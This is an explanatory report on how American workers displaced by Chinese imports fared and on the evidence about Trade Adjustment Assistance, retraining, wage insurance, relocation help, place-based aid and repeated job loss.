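Moving to another region was even rarer. In the first two years of the shock, the number of workers leaving an exposed zone for a job elsewhere fell by about 0.5% of the working-age population, and in 2019 it was still down by 0.3%. The fall was mostly among white workers and people without degrees. Black and Hispanic workers and college graduates left in greater numbers, as the standard models predict.

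Autor and colleagues list three possible reasons why people stayed, and their data cannot separate them:

- Workers may lack the money to move or be unwilling to leave family and friends. Losing a job makes the first problem worse.
- Public benefits cushion the loss of income, and housing gets cheaper in a declining town. Someone who sells a house in such a town may not be able to afford one in a growing city.
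- The places where a worker could use the same skills may be in trouble too. A furniture maker would naturally look in other furniture towns, which Chinese imports were hitting at the same time.

The third reason is consistent with another finding, that exposed zones also received fewer workers from elsewhere. Some people in other places may have stayed put because the exposed zones had stopped hiring. If several places that need the same skills decline together, workers in each have fewer places to move to. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers do not know where the missing arrivals would have come from.

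### Why the losses last

A laid-off worker could earn less for years because the old job taught skills that only that employer needed, because the old employer paid better than the new one, or because time out of work itself lowers later pay. *Job Displacement and Job Mobility* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2021) compares these explanations using payroll records from five American states. It covers workers aged 25 to 55 who left a job they had held for at least three years and found another employer within two years.

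How long people were out of work mattered most. The figures below compare people who left their jobs in spring 2005 with similar workers who stayed.

| Time until the next job | Earnings per quarter, six years later |
|---|---|
| Started in the same quarter | Little lasting difference |
| Started in the next quarter | Over $1,000 lower |
| Four to eight full quarters without work | Over $3,000 lower |

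Among people who had been out of work for the same length of time, those who left firms that had shed at least 30% of their staff did about as well as those who left healthy firms. This was true in both the boom of 1999 and the deep recession of 2009.

People who moved straight to a new employer had little lasting loss, even when they were leaving a collapsing firm. This is evidence against the idea that losing firm-specific skill is the main cause, because workers lose that skill when they leave a job, however long they take to start the next one. The idea that skills decay through disuse does not fit well either, because the losses were already large after a gap of about three months and persisted for years after people returned to work. Fallick and colleagues consider decay unlikely but have no direct evidence against it.

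Lost employer pay premiums explain the earnings losses better. An employer's premium is how much more it pays than other firms would pay the same person, which economists estimate by following people as they change jobs. Workers who were out of work for a year or more ended up at firms with premiums at least 9% lower, while those who moved directly to a new job went to firms that paid about 2% more. These changes account for roughly half of the change in earnings. The pay premium and time out of work partly overlap as explanations, because well-paying firms tend to recruit people who already have jobs, so people who have been out of work restart at lower-paying firms.

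In 2000, 84% of factory workers were in industries that paid above-average premiums, compared with 39% of other workers, so more of them had a high premium to lose. By 2019, factory workers who had started in high-premium industries in exposed places were as likely to have a job as their counterparts elsewhere, but less likely to work in a high-premium industry. The whole difference came from people who had left manufacturing for low-premium industries.

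Specific skills probably still matter, though industry-specific skills matter more than firm-specific ones. The clearest example is the Danish textile workers with manufacturing qualifications. Workers with such training may also spend longer looking for a job that uses it. If so, some of the effect of losing skills would show up in the data as an effect of joblessness.

It is also uncertain how much of the loss joblessness itself causes, because people with worse prospects may both take longer to find work and earn less when they do. When Fallick and colleagues controlled for each worker's previous pay and its trend, the link between longer joblessness and larger losses weakened somewhat but did not disappear. They also left out anyone who had not found a job within two years, so their averages exclude the people who fared worst. Their results make a long jobless spell the best available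 warning sign of a lasting loss, but they do not establish how much the same worker would have gained by finding a job six months sooner.

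## Did Trade Adjustment Assistance and its retraining work?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the main US program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Most displaced workers never used it, and the two best-known evaluations disagree about whether it helped those who did. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reported a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018) found that approval for TAA raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Hyman's method better accounts for differences between workers who got help and those who didn't, but the $50,000 estimate is imprecise and may be too high. The yearly gains had also almost disappeared by the tenth year.

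### How the program worked

The first step in getting help was a petition covering a workplace, filed with the US Department of Labor. If the furniture factory in fictional Millbrook laid off 300 people, any three of them could file one, as could the company, a union or a state job center. An investigator in Washington, who could subpoena company records, then decided whether the factory's sales or production had fallen because of imports or because the firm had moved production abroad. From 2002, workers at an affected firm's suppliers could qualify too.

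If the investigator certified the petition, it covered everyone the factory laid off from a year before the filing until two years after the decision. The state got the workers' names from the employer and wrote to them, and each worker then had to apply and meet an enrollment deadline.

Under the rules in force from 2002 to 2009, a typical worker could receive two years of income support: 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment benefits, 26 more weeks at the same rate, and another 52 weeks while training full time. TAA also paid tuition, most often for job-specific courses at community colleges and vocational centers. Workers could get a waiver from the training requirement and still collect the basic payments, and about half of participants never took TAA-funded training. Hyman reports that from 2001 to 2016 the program typically spent $7,500 a year per recipient on training and $15,000 on income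 support. Wage insurance for workers over 50 and help with moving costs were much smaller parts of the program.

### Why it reached so few people

Congress created TAA in 1962 to win support for lower tariffs, but workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their layoff. The government received 26 petitions in the first six years and approved none, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The first approvals came in November 1969.

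After Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, the program certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Studies from that period found that recipients were more likely than other displaced workers to be called back to their old jobs, so some of the money supported people who did not need to adjust. In 1981 Congress cut the payments and the Reagan administration tightened enforcement, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

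The 2009 expansion opened TAA to service workers and offered people in training up to two and a half years of income support. Certified petitions rose from about 350 a quarter to more than 700, partly because of the recession and partly because some petitioners had waited for the better terms. The program covered about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980.

But investigators fell behind and took about six quarters to bring decision times close to normal. D'Amico and Schochet describe long waiting lists for training and few jobs for people who finished it. This is direct evidence that adjustment capacity (the number of displaced workers that training, placement and hiring can move into new work each year) does not grow as fast as eligibility. The expansion expired in 2011. Congress restored much of it later that year but let the whole program lapse in 2022, and TAA now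 serves only workers approved before then.

To show how few people TAA reached, Equitable Growth sets as many as 2 million jobs lost to the China shock in the early to mid-2000s against the roughly 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered from 2004 to 2006. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The first figure is a total and the others are annual, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A rough calculation puts them on the same footing by spreading the losses over the seven years from 2000 to 2007:

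| Jobs lost to Chinese imports, 2000–2007 | Jobs lost per year | Workers TAA covered, as a share | Workers entering training, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (the figure Equitable Growth uses) | 286,000 | 45% | At most 17% |
| 1 million (closer to the detailed estimates) | 143,000 | 91% | At most 35% |

These shares are only a rough guide because TAA also covered people displaced by imports from other countries, and employers cut many of the lost jobs by not refilling positions, without laying anyone off. Most of the shortfall in training came after certification if the lower estimate of job losses is right, but more of it came before if the higher one is, because TAA then covered less than half of the losses. Under either estimate, no more than about four in ten covered workers went on to train.

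Among eligible workers who did not apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance, 36% told the evaluation's interviewers that they had found a job, but 38% did not know enough about the program or how to apply. The share of eligible workers who took part ranged from 30% or less in some states to more than 80% in others, which suggests that much depended on how states ran the program.

### What the matched comparison found

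The Labor Department hired two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to evaluate TAA. Because the law entitled every covered worker to help, the evaluators could not assign it at random. Instead, they matched TAA participants with ineligible unemployed workers from similar areas who had similar ages, education, earnings and years of service. Most people in both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. Interviewers followed them for about four years.

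Participants did worse than the comparison group at first, as expected, because two-thirds of them took some training and they stayed in the program for 80 weeks on average. They then caught up but did not clearly overtake the group. In the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the group on one measure and about the same on another.

Participants bore $26,837 of the $53,802 loss, because the extra benefits did not make up for lower earnings. The rest of society bore the other $26,965, a little over half of which was the cost of the program. Participants could still come out ahead if they earned at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

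Results also differed between participants who trained and those who didn't. Participants who took income support without TAA-funded training had lower employment and earnings than their comparison group throughout the four years. Those who trained had similar employment to their comparison group by the fourth year, but still earned less. Among people who had taken job-specific training and were working in the fourth year, only 37% worked in the occupation they had trained for. Those who did earned $5,000 to $6,000 more than trainees working in other fields, but this may be because more employable trainees were more likely to find matching jobs.

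Equitable Growth describes two earlier Mathematica studies, one from 1981 and one of workers from the late 1980s, that also found little benefit. In 2011 the economists Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no evidence that TAA improved employment overall. But they estimated that its training raised the chance of finding work by 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with recipients who did not train.

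### What the lenient investigators revealed

Hyman estimated TAA's effect using the fact that some investigators approved many more petitions than others in the same industry. Suppose two similar furniture factories lay off workers, and one petition goes to an investigator who approves 80% of cases while the other goes to one who approves 40%. By Hyman's estimates, workers at the first factory would be about 24 percentage points more likely to get TAA. If they then earned an average of $240 a year more than workers at the second, TAA must have raised earnings by about $1,000 a year ($240 divided by 0.24) for workers who got it only because their petition went to the more lenient investigator.

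This method works only if petitions are assigned to investigators almost at random. Hyman found that the department assigned them mainly by workload and by investigators' experience with an industry, so he compared workers within narrow industries and adjusted for each investigator's specialization. After these adjustments, lenient and strict investigators had cases with similar workers, and approval had no apparent effect on earnings before the layoffs, as expected if assignment was close to random.

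Hyman found that approved workers earned more after the training period when he used differences in investigators' leniency to estimate the effect of approval. When he compared approved and denied workers directly, the approved ones earned $964 a year less.

The table gives his estimates of how much approval changed average annual earnings, in 2010 dollars. Year 0 is the year of the petition decision. The last two columns split states by whether their TAA trainees trained for more or less time than the median.

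| Years after decision | All workers | States with longer training | States with shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | −$5,400 | −$6,700 | −$2,500 |
| 2–4 | +$8,100 | +$6,300 | +$11,400 |
| 5–7 | +$7,800 | +$8,700 | +$7,000 |
| 8–9 | +$4,900 | +$5,900 | +$4,200 |
| 10 | +$1,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Total, years 0–9 | +$46,900 | +$43,300 | +$58,600 |

The widely quoted $50,000 gain is net of the income workers gave up while training, but not of what taxpayers spent. Adding up all eleven yearly estimates gives about $47,900, which is gains of $58,700 minus about $10,800 forgone in the first two years. Hyman attributes about two-thirds of the gain to people working more and one-third to higher pay.

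### Why the two evaluations disagree

The matched comparison could adjust for age or previous pay, but not for everything that led people to enroll in TAA. People who quickly found work had little reason to join, so participants were probably having a harder time finding it. Matching on characteristics from before the layoff would miss this difference.

The evaluation's figures support this concern. According to the Labor Department's *TAA Program Benefits and Services under the 2002 Benefits*, participants could draw TAA's extra income support only after using up their ordinary unemployment benefits. Muhlhausen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013), a critical essay for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that 83% of participants used up those benefits, compared with 45% of the comparison group. The evaluators therefore also compared participants only with people who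 had used up their benefits. On that comparison, participants would need to earn $757 a year more from the fifth year on to gain overall, about a third of the original figure.

That second comparison may be too favorable to TAA. The promise of paid training probably kept some people on benefits who would otherwise have taken a job, and matching them with people who couldn't find work would hide this effect. The evaluators treat the two results as lower and upper bounds.

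Hyman's method largely avoids the problem because it compares everyone covered by a petition, whether or not they enrolled.

Mathematica's shorter follow-up can explain only part of why its results differ from Hyman's. In Hyman's estimates, approved workers were only about $4,800 ahead in total by the end of year 3, a tenth of the eventual gain, so a four-year study would have missed nearly all of it. But his workers were already earning $9,300 a year more in year 3, while Mathematica's participants were at best level with their comparison group at about that stage.

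Hyman's gains from year 4 to year 10 add up to about $43,000. Roughly calculated, adding them to Mathematica's accounts would more than cover the participants' own loss of $26,837, but not the whole loss of $53,802. This is generous to TAA, since it assumes that people who were not ahead after four years would suddenly move well ahead.

About half of the trainees in Mathematica's study finished their courses after the Great Recession began. Many in the comparison group had gone back to work while employers were still hiring. The petitions in Hyman's study date from 1990 to 2011, so his average includes years with better job markets.

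In Hyman's data, the gains from TAA were almost twice as large for workers from counties with above-median unemployment. Approval also made these workers about 20 percentage points more likely to leave their commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Most of the earnings gains seem to have gone to people who moved or changed industry, although such people may differ from those who stayed. TAA may therefore have worked best when one place was in trouble and others were hiring, and few places were hiring in 2008 and 2009.

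Hyman's estimate depends on petitions that a strict investigator would reject and a lenient one would approve, so it may not apply to layoffs that imports obviously caused. The estimate did not differ significantly, though, between industries where the trade connection was clear and those where it was doubtful. His sample covers 24 states, not including Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin, and consists mostly of workers from stand-alone factories who had earned less than $50,000 a year.

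The size of the effect is a bigger concern. Hyman's estimate averages over all workers covered by a petition, including those who never enrolled, so he considers it a lower bound on what participants gained. If only about half of eligible workers took part, as in Mathematica's study, $47,900 per covered worker implies about $96,000 per participant. That is three and a half times their average annual pay before the layoff, which is hard to believe for a course that usually lasted two years or less.

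More of Hyman's workers may have enrolled, or the true effect may be smaller than his estimate, which is imprecise. Pooling all the years after training, Hyman estimates a gain of $10,256 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $300 to $20,200. The yearly figures in the table average only $6,500 after training.

TAA probably raised the earnings of the people it covered, but nobody has measured well by how much. The $53,802 loss is a poor estimate of the program's long-run value because the study ended too early and took place at an especially bad time. But the $50,000 gain does not show that the program was worth its cost.

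Hyman estimates that the annual return on TAA spending is 9.1% if raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy an extra 25 cents, and zero if it costs an extra 75 cents. He also calculates that each dollar of public spending produced $1.14 in benefits. That figure appears to leave out the earnings that workers gave up during training, and subtracting them would bring it below 90 cents. It also leaves out the value of income support to the workers who received it, which would raise the figure.

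### How quickly the gains faded

The gains stayed between about $6,400 and $9,300 a year from year 2 to year 7, then fell to about $5,000 in years 8 and 9 and $1,000 in year 10. Year-to-year changes are uncertain, but workers had received about four-fifths of the total gain by year 7.

Hyman suggests that the training taught skills that were in demand for a while and then became outdated. Approval for TAA had no detectable effect on formal education, and 62% of the training led to vocational qualifications, usually from courses shorter than a college degree. The jobs people most often trained for from 2001 to 2007 make Hyman's explanation plausible. They included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator and medical assistant, and several involved routine office work that software could increasingly do. Former makers of men's clothing often retrained as sewing machine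 operators, which prepared them for an industry that was still losing jobs to imports.

The gap would also close if workers without TAA gradually caught up, even if the training kept its value. The yearly differences cannot show whether this happened or the skills became outdated. Workers would need training again in a second wave if their skills had become outdated, but if other workers caught up, the training mainly sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

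Hyman argues that longer training protected workers against the decline in gains, because gains did not fade in the same way in states with longer training. His yearly estimates support this only in part. Gains in those states peaked later, at about $9,600 in years 6 and 7, but fell to about $5,800 by year 9. In states with shorter training, they peaked at $12,400 in year 3 and fell to $4,300. Workers in the shorter-training states initially gave up less income and were about $15,000 further ahead in total by year 9.

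States also differed in ways besides course length, including how much they spent on training and education. Among individual trainees in Mathematica's study, D'Amico and Schochet found no link between the length of training and later work or earnings. Trainees waited 32 weeks on average between claiming unemployment benefits and starting a course, and those who began within 13 weeks worked and earned more in the fourth year than those who waited a year or longer. Motivated people may start sooner, so this only suggests that starting sooner helps, but it fits the evidence that long spells without work go with lasting losses in pay. The program caused part of the delay, because some workers had to wait for a decision on their petition.

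### Did assistance reduce the backlash against trade?

TAA had a political purpose as well as an economic one. The evaluators calculated that if the program made it even modestly easier to pass free-trade policies, its benefits would exceed its costs. By the 1970s, many unions called it "burial insurance" for jobs they thought the government should have protected.

Equitable Growth summarizes three studies that suggest the program did soften opposition to trade:

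- **Voting in 2004.** Yotam Margalit (2011) found that voters punished the party in power more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The difference was larger in places where the government had denied more workers' applications for TAA. Margalit found no sign that officials were simply denying more applications in Democratic-leaning counties.
- **Demands for tariffs.** Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data and found that counties with more approved TAA petitions later filed fewer requests for tariff protection. Rejected petitions had no such effect.
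- **Support for Donald Trump in 2016.** Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher approval rates gave Trump a lower share of the vote in both the Republican primary and the general election. The effects were statistically significant but modest.

All three studies compare places, and places that win approval may differ in other ways. For example, a factory with a capable union or a cooperative employer may be better at both getting petitions approved and helping people find work. Hyman's comparison of lenient and strict investigators could help separate the effect of approval from these differences, since which investigator a petition happens to get should be unrelated to a county's politics.

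The studies also concern petition approval, but most of TAA's political promise depended on people knowing that help would come. Workers who had never heard of the program, or whose petitions the government rejected, had little reason to think it made lower tariffs a fair bargain.

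## Did wage insurance, relocation help or aid to places do better?

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, has stronger evidence than relocation payments or aid to places. Among Americans laid off at around age 50, eligibility raised earnings by about $18,000 over four years, and the program saved the government more than it cost. But similar schemes in Canada and Germany did much less, and the American result may not hold for younger workers or a much larger program. Congress spent so little on moving costs and on trade-hit towns that economists have had little to evaluate.

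### How the payments worked

To qualify for wage insurance under TAA, a worker had to be at least 50 and take a new job that paid less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year. The government paid the worker half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. The money went directly to the worker, and employers generally did not know who received it.

Some sources date the wage insurance program to 2002 and others to 2009 because Congress set up a pilot in 2002 and replaced it with a permanent program in 2009. Under the pilot's rules, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks of losing the old one, and few people used it. The permanent program dropped the deadline and, until 2011, also had higher limits of $55,000 for the new salary and $12,000 for the total payment. In July 2021 the law largely went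 back to the pilot's rules, and a year later all of TAA closed to new applicants.

Suppose a 55-year-old furniture maker in the fictional town of Millbrook used to earn $46,000 a year and receives several job offers.

| Yearly pay in the new job | Yearly wage insurance payment | Total yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| $34,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $3,000 | $43,000 |
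| $46,000 | None | $46,000 |

If the furniture maker quickly takes the $34,000 job, the payments are $500 a month and reach the $10,000 cap after 20 months. Waiting can reduce the total, because the two-year payment period starts when the worker finds a job or uses up ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever comes first. If the worker uses up 26 weeks of benefits and then searches for another six months before taking the same job, only 18 months of payments remain, worth $9,000.

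Economists expected wage insurance to get people back to work sooner. The $34,000 and $40,000 jobs differ by $6,000 in pay but only $3,000 in total income, so workers gain less by holding out for the better one. The payments also make any job that pays less than the old one more attractive relative to unemployment, which gives workers more reason to search hard. The risk was that people would settle for worse jobs and still be in them when the payments stopped.

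### What happened at the age limit

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the program's effect. They followed 76,500 workers in 24 states and Washington, DC, who lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013 at about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA. Workers laid off just after turning 50 should be much like those laid off just before turning 50, but only the older group could get wage insurance immediately. Both groups could get TAA's training and extended unemployment benefits if the government had approved their firm's petition.

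The table shows the effect of being eligible for wage insurance, whether or not a worker received a payment. The earnings figures exclude the payments.

| Outcome over four years | Workers just under 50 | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Found a new job at some point | 80% | No detectable change |
| First spell without work | 5.9 quarters | 1.0 quarter shorter |
| Total time without work | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters shorter |
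| Pay in the first full quarter of the new job | $7,929 | No detectable change |
| Total earnings | $68,630 | $18,260 higher |

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. That advantage disappeared by the end of the fourth year because ineligible workers found work too.

The estimate needs a large adjustment for American disability insurance, which becomes easier to get at 50, so some people stop working at that age whether or not they are eligible for wage insurance. To measure this, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers who could not get wage insurance at any age because the government had denied their TAA petitions. Two years after the layoff, employment among these workers was 7.7 percentage points lower just above 50 than just below it, while among approved workers it was 8.8 points higher. The researchers treat the difference,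 roughly 16.5 points, as the effect of wage insurance.

Nearly half of that estimate therefore comes from the adjustment for denied workers. The estimate would be too large if approved workers, who had TAA's income support to live on, were less inclined to turn to disability benefits. A test at age 55 gives some evidence that they weren't. Disability rules loosen again at that age while wage insurance stays the same, and approved workers' employment fell by about as much at 55 as denied workers' employment had at 50. Without the adjustment, approved workers just over 50 had earned about $10,000 more than those just under 50 by the third year, and the lead then changed little, according to a chart in NBER's short research summary, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024).

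The choice of sample matters less. The main estimate covers only the approved petitions, about half of the total, where a statistical model predicted that many workers would use wage insurance. When that restriction was loosened or tightened, the four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

### Why earnings rose

About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from people being employed for more of the four years. The rest came from higher pay among people who had jobs, mostly in the fourth year.

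The wage insurance program did not help workers move into growing industries, despite some supporters' hopes. About 63% of workers just under 50 had changed industry within three years of their layoff. Eligibility for wage insurance had no detectable effect on that share, on how often people moved to a job in another county, or on the size and age of the firms that hired them.

The feared drop in pay did not appear either. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner, which probably offset their willingness to accept lower offers, because employers tend to pay less to people who have been out of work for longer. This fits Fallick and colleagues' finding that even a one-quarter gap between jobs is associated with a lasting loss of earnings.

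Hyman and colleagues checked this explanation with a job search model in which wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. When they removed that feature, the model's estimate of how much wage insurance shortens joblessness was about 40% smaller. Their model predicts a reduction of only about half a quarter, compared with a full quarter in the data. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is another reason to treat the headline estimate as somewhat high.

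### Whether it really pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the program cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, with $2,970 going to payments and $149 to administration. The government gained a combined $10,818 from higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. On these estimates, the program saved the government money, so the case for it does not depend on valuing the workers' gains. The result holds without the disability adjustment.

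It is less clear that a broader program would pay for itself. More than half of the government's gain came from paying less in unemployment benefits, and TAA's benefits could last two years or more. Ordinary benefits usually stop after 26 weeks, when many displaced workers are still looking for work. Getting them back to work a quarter sooner saves nothing on benefits that have already ended. By a rough calculation using the study's 19.3% income tax rate, the tax on an extra $18,260 of earnings is about $3,500, just enough to cover the program's cost. The tax on an extra $10,000 is $1,930, which would not cover it.

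Wage insurance could also work differently on a larger scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for TAA wage insurance, so employers had no reason to adjust the wages they offered. If half of all job applicants had a subsidy, some employers could offer less and let the government make up part of the difference. Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have got. The comparison at age 50 cannot detect either effect.

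### Wage insurance compared with training

Many of the workers just under 50 were in TAA-funded courses, which kept them out of work for a year or two, so training may account for part of the early gap in employment.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compares two age groups among 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. Under TAA, 30% of those aged 50–54 received wage insurance, compared with 5% of those aged 45–49, most of whom took training. For about three years, the older group was more likely to be employed. After that, employment was similar, and the older group earned slightly less relative to their old pay. The researchers read this as a sign that wage insurance and training may do about equally well in the long run. This comparison is rougher than the one at the age limit because work prospects worsen with each year of age, which makes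 wage insurance look less effective than it is.

The time horizon therefore affects which program looks better. Hyman's study of retraining found large gains up to seven years after a petition's approval, but the main wage insurance study stops at four years. Wage insurance's $18,260 lead could shrink in later years as trainees see their gains. But wage insurance was much cheaper, and no one had to guess which occupations would be hiring two years later.

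### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two foreign schemes paid displaced workers in nearly the same way.

| | United States, from 2009 | Canada, mid-1990s | Germany, 2003–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 and over | Any | 50 and over |
| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% for two years | 75% for up to two years | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second |
| Main hurdle | Two-year clock starts when ordinary benefits end | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the new job |

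The Canadian scheme, the Earnings Supplement Project, was a randomized experiment, which makes it the most rigorous test of the three. In *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (2010), Jean-Pierre Voyer, president of the organization that ran it, reports that 8,144 displaced workers in five cities took part and half of them received the offer. The offer raised the share who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But after 15 months, the people who received it were earning 4.6% less on average, perhaps because a few had taken worse jobs than they otherwise would have. The offer did not reduce spending on unemployment benefits, and it cost the government a net 1,340 Canadian dollars for each person who received it.

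Six in ten people offered the subsidy did not find a full-time job in time to qualify, and only two in ten ever received a payment. The 26-week deadline probably explains part of the weak result. The American pilot had the same deadline and also attracted few workers, and over 30% of the eligible Americans who found work under the later rules took longer than 26 weeks. The job market is a second likely reason. The Americans just under 50 spent nearly a year and a half out of work on average in the aftermath of the Great Recession, so a subsidy had more room to shorten joblessness.

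Voyer warns that an earnings supplement creates no jobs and would achieve little where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Hyman and colleagues found some evidence against this in American data, where the effects of wage insurance did not differ significantly between counties with high and low unemployment. Neither source covers a local collapse as severe as the one in the hardest-hit furniture towns.

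In Germany the problem was partly that few people had heard of the scheme. For *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (2016), Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan mailed a brochure about it to randomly chosen eligible unemployed men. The mailing raised awareness by about 20 percentage points. More men aged 50–54 then claimed the payments, but they were no more likely to find work, so the extra money apparently went to people who would have taken those jobs anyway. The brochure raised the chance of finding a job by about 4 percentage points in the medium run among men aged 55–59, and had no effect on those over 60.

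The German payments may have been too small to change many decisions. In one example from the study, a single person whose monthly salary fell from €4,000 to €3,500 received €111 a month, half of the loss after taxes and social contributions. The experiment also tested a brochure, not the payments themselves, so it gives little evidence about how a better-known or more generous scheme would have worked.

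Besides subsidies, help with looking for work can also shorten joblessness. *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers* (De Groot and van der Klaauw, 2026) studied about 50,000 older unemployed people in the Netherlands, some of whom received intensive job-search help focused on using their social networks. Participation increased exits from unemployment benefits by 4.4 percentage points and saved about €715 in benefits per person, at a cost of €470. These people had lost their jobs for all sorts of reasons, and the help might work less well in a town where most of someone's contacts lost their jobs at the same factory.

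### Would it work for younger workers?

The American estimates apply to people laid off at about age 50. Hyman and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race or education, but their study depended on the age limit, so it can't measure the effect of wage insurance on a 30-year-old.

Wage insurance might work better or worse for younger workers. They have more years to benefit from learning a new trade, so they might use the subsidy to start at the bottom of a growing industry, as its supporters originally hoped. For the same reason, they have more to lose if a temporary payment draws them away from training and into a job with poor prospects. The Canadian experiment had no age limit, which makes it the more relevant evidence for a program open to everyone. Its results were weak, but it also had the 26-week deadline, so it is unclear how much of the difference from the American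 program was due to age and how much to the rules.

### Help with moving

TAA offered relocation payments from 1962, and the 2009 expansion increased them. The State of Alaska's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)*, a guide for applicants, notes that people on wage insurance could claim them too. The main evaluations measured TAA as a package, so the effect of the relocation payments alone is unknown.

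Hyman found that TAA approval made some workers more likely to leave their commuting zone, which shows that displaced workers will sometimes move when they have help. The finding can't separate the effects of the training, the income support and the moving allowance. Wage insurance alone did not make people more likely to work in a new county.

Money is probably not the main thing that keeps most people from moving. In group interviews during the Canadian experiment, nearly all the displaced workers said that relocating was not an option. Paying moving costs does little about the other reasons people stay.

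### Aid to places

Since most displaced workers stay put, bringing jobs to them seems sensible, but the United States has hardly tried this in its trade policy. After the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the Community Adjustment and Investment Program offered loans, loan guarantees and grants in counties that had lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada. Equitable Growth reports that the government allocated the program less than $45 million and took over three years to write the guidelines and start paying out. By a rough calculation, TAA spent about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022, so $45 million would have helped fewer than 1,700 workers at that rate.

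The Senate passed a more ambitious program for communities in 2002, but Congress removed it from the final law. A new version became law in 2009, during the recession. Congress repealed it by 2012, arguing that it duplicated the work of the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency with a modest budget.

Neither program was large enough or lasted long enough for economists to measure its effect on a local economy. The better evidence comes from efforts unrelated to imports. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that has built dams and other infrastructure in a poor part of the South since the 1930s. They compared the region with others where Congress considered creating similar agencies but never did. Manufacturing employment kept growing faster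 in the Tennessee Valley long after the federal subsidies ended, as one would expect if firms benefit from being near each other.

Kline and Moretti also estimated that the infrastructure made manufacturing more productive nationally, with benefits that exceeded its cost. But they found that the gains from firms clustering in the valley came at the expense of clusters elsewhere. A program for trade-hit towns could help them partly by taking jobs from other places, which might still be worthwhile if losing those jobs does less harm there.

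In *Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities* (2020), Timothy Bartik argues for aid to distressed places because a new job there often raises the employment rate more than one in a booming area. He criticizes state and local governments for spending most of their money on tax breaks for large companies, with little regard for where jobs are scarce. He considers services such as advice for small manufacturers and training designed for particular employers a cheaper way to create jobs.

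The jobs that place-based aid creates may also go to people other than displaced workers, since young people and immigrants took most of the new work in American zones exposed to the China shock. A town could replace every lost job and still leave its former factory workers little better off. For much the same reason, Barreto and colleagues recommend combining aid to places with support for displaced workers. Little research tests whether that combination, or any aid to places, has softened a trade shock.

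## What happens when workers or places are hit more than once?

People who lose one job are more likely than others to lose another, and the later losses seem to cause much of the lasting damage. In the best-known American study, displaced workers were still earning about 9% less six or more years later, but those who avoided a second displacement earned only 1% less. Later studies differ on how much of the damage comes from the second loss. Economists know less about places. The largest import shocks to the United States mostly hit different regions, and no study appears to have measured whether a second shock does more harm than a first.

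### The cost of a second displacement

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, asks people who recently started a job what happened to their previous one. Ann Huff Stevens used the answers to identify people who had lost jobs in plant closings and layoffs. Her paper, *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, appeared in a journal in 1997 under a different title. She measured how each person's own pay changed over time, which removes fixed differences between people, such as schooling.

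| | Year after displacement | Six or more years later | Six or more years later, if not displaced again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings | −25% | −9% | −1% |
| Wages | −12% | −9% | −4% |

The overall figure of 9% is an average of people who lost another job and people who didn't, so the first group must have done much worse than 9%, by an amount that depends on the group's size. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski, 2017) used a longer run of the same survey and found that the yearly risk of another displacement is above 10% in the first couple of years, then falls back to the sample's average of 4.5% after about ten. If the risk declines steadily in between, roughly 40% of displaced workers lose another job within six years, or somewhat fewer if the same people keep losing jobs.

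A rough calculation gives the loss for displaced workers who lose another job. If they make up a share $s$ of all displaced workers and earn $L$ percent less, while the rest earn 1% less, the average loss is $sL + (1-s)$ percent. If that average is 9%, then $L = 1 + 8/s$.

| Share displaced again | Implied earnings loss for that group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 17% |

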